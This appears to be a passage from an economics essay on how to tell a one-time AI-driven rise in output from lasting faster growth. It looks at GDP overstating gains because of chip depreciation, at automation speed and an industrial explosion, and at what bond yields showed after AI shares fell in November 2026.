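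GDP can also exaggerate gains, because it counts new machines without subtracting the ones that wear out. GATE assumes that 30 per cent of the world's AI chips wear out each year. If an economy put a quarter of its output into such chips, it would soon have to spend much of that money on replacements. GDP could then grow explosively for some time while people consumed little more than before. Consumption per person, and output after subtracting wear, would show how much of the growth was reaching people.

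### A one-time rise or lasting faster growth

If AI raises output by 19 per cent over ten years, which is Jones's estimate for replacing all cognitive labour, growth would be about 1.8 percentage points higher for that decade and then return to 2 per cent. During the decade, GDP figures alone could not distinguish this from a permanent rise in growth to 3.8 per cent. If growth stayed high once most firms were using AI, that would suggest the rise was permanent, but growth would have to keep rising to be super-exponential.

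Evidence on whether machines keep taking over new kinds of work could arrive sooner. It matters because improvements at a fixed set of tasks soon stop adding much to growth. With σ at 0.3, sustaining growth of 10 per cent a year would require automation to proceed about four times as fast as Jones and Tonetti estimate it did in the past.

Faster progress in fields such as energy, materials and medicine would suggest that AI was also speeding up technological growth outside computing. But a single wave of discoveries could be a one-time gain, so the faster progress would have to continue after researchers had used up the easiest opportunities. The clearest sign of an industrial explosion would be that robots, factories and power supply kept doubling, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

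Bond markets might give an earlier but less reliable signal. If investors expected a ten-year boom, real yields for those ten years should rise, while the real yields they expected after that should stay about the same. If they expected permanently faster growth, both should rise. When AI shares fell in November 2026, the later yields did not. This suggests that investors had not expected AI to make growth permanently faster, unless worries about government debt kept those yields from falling.
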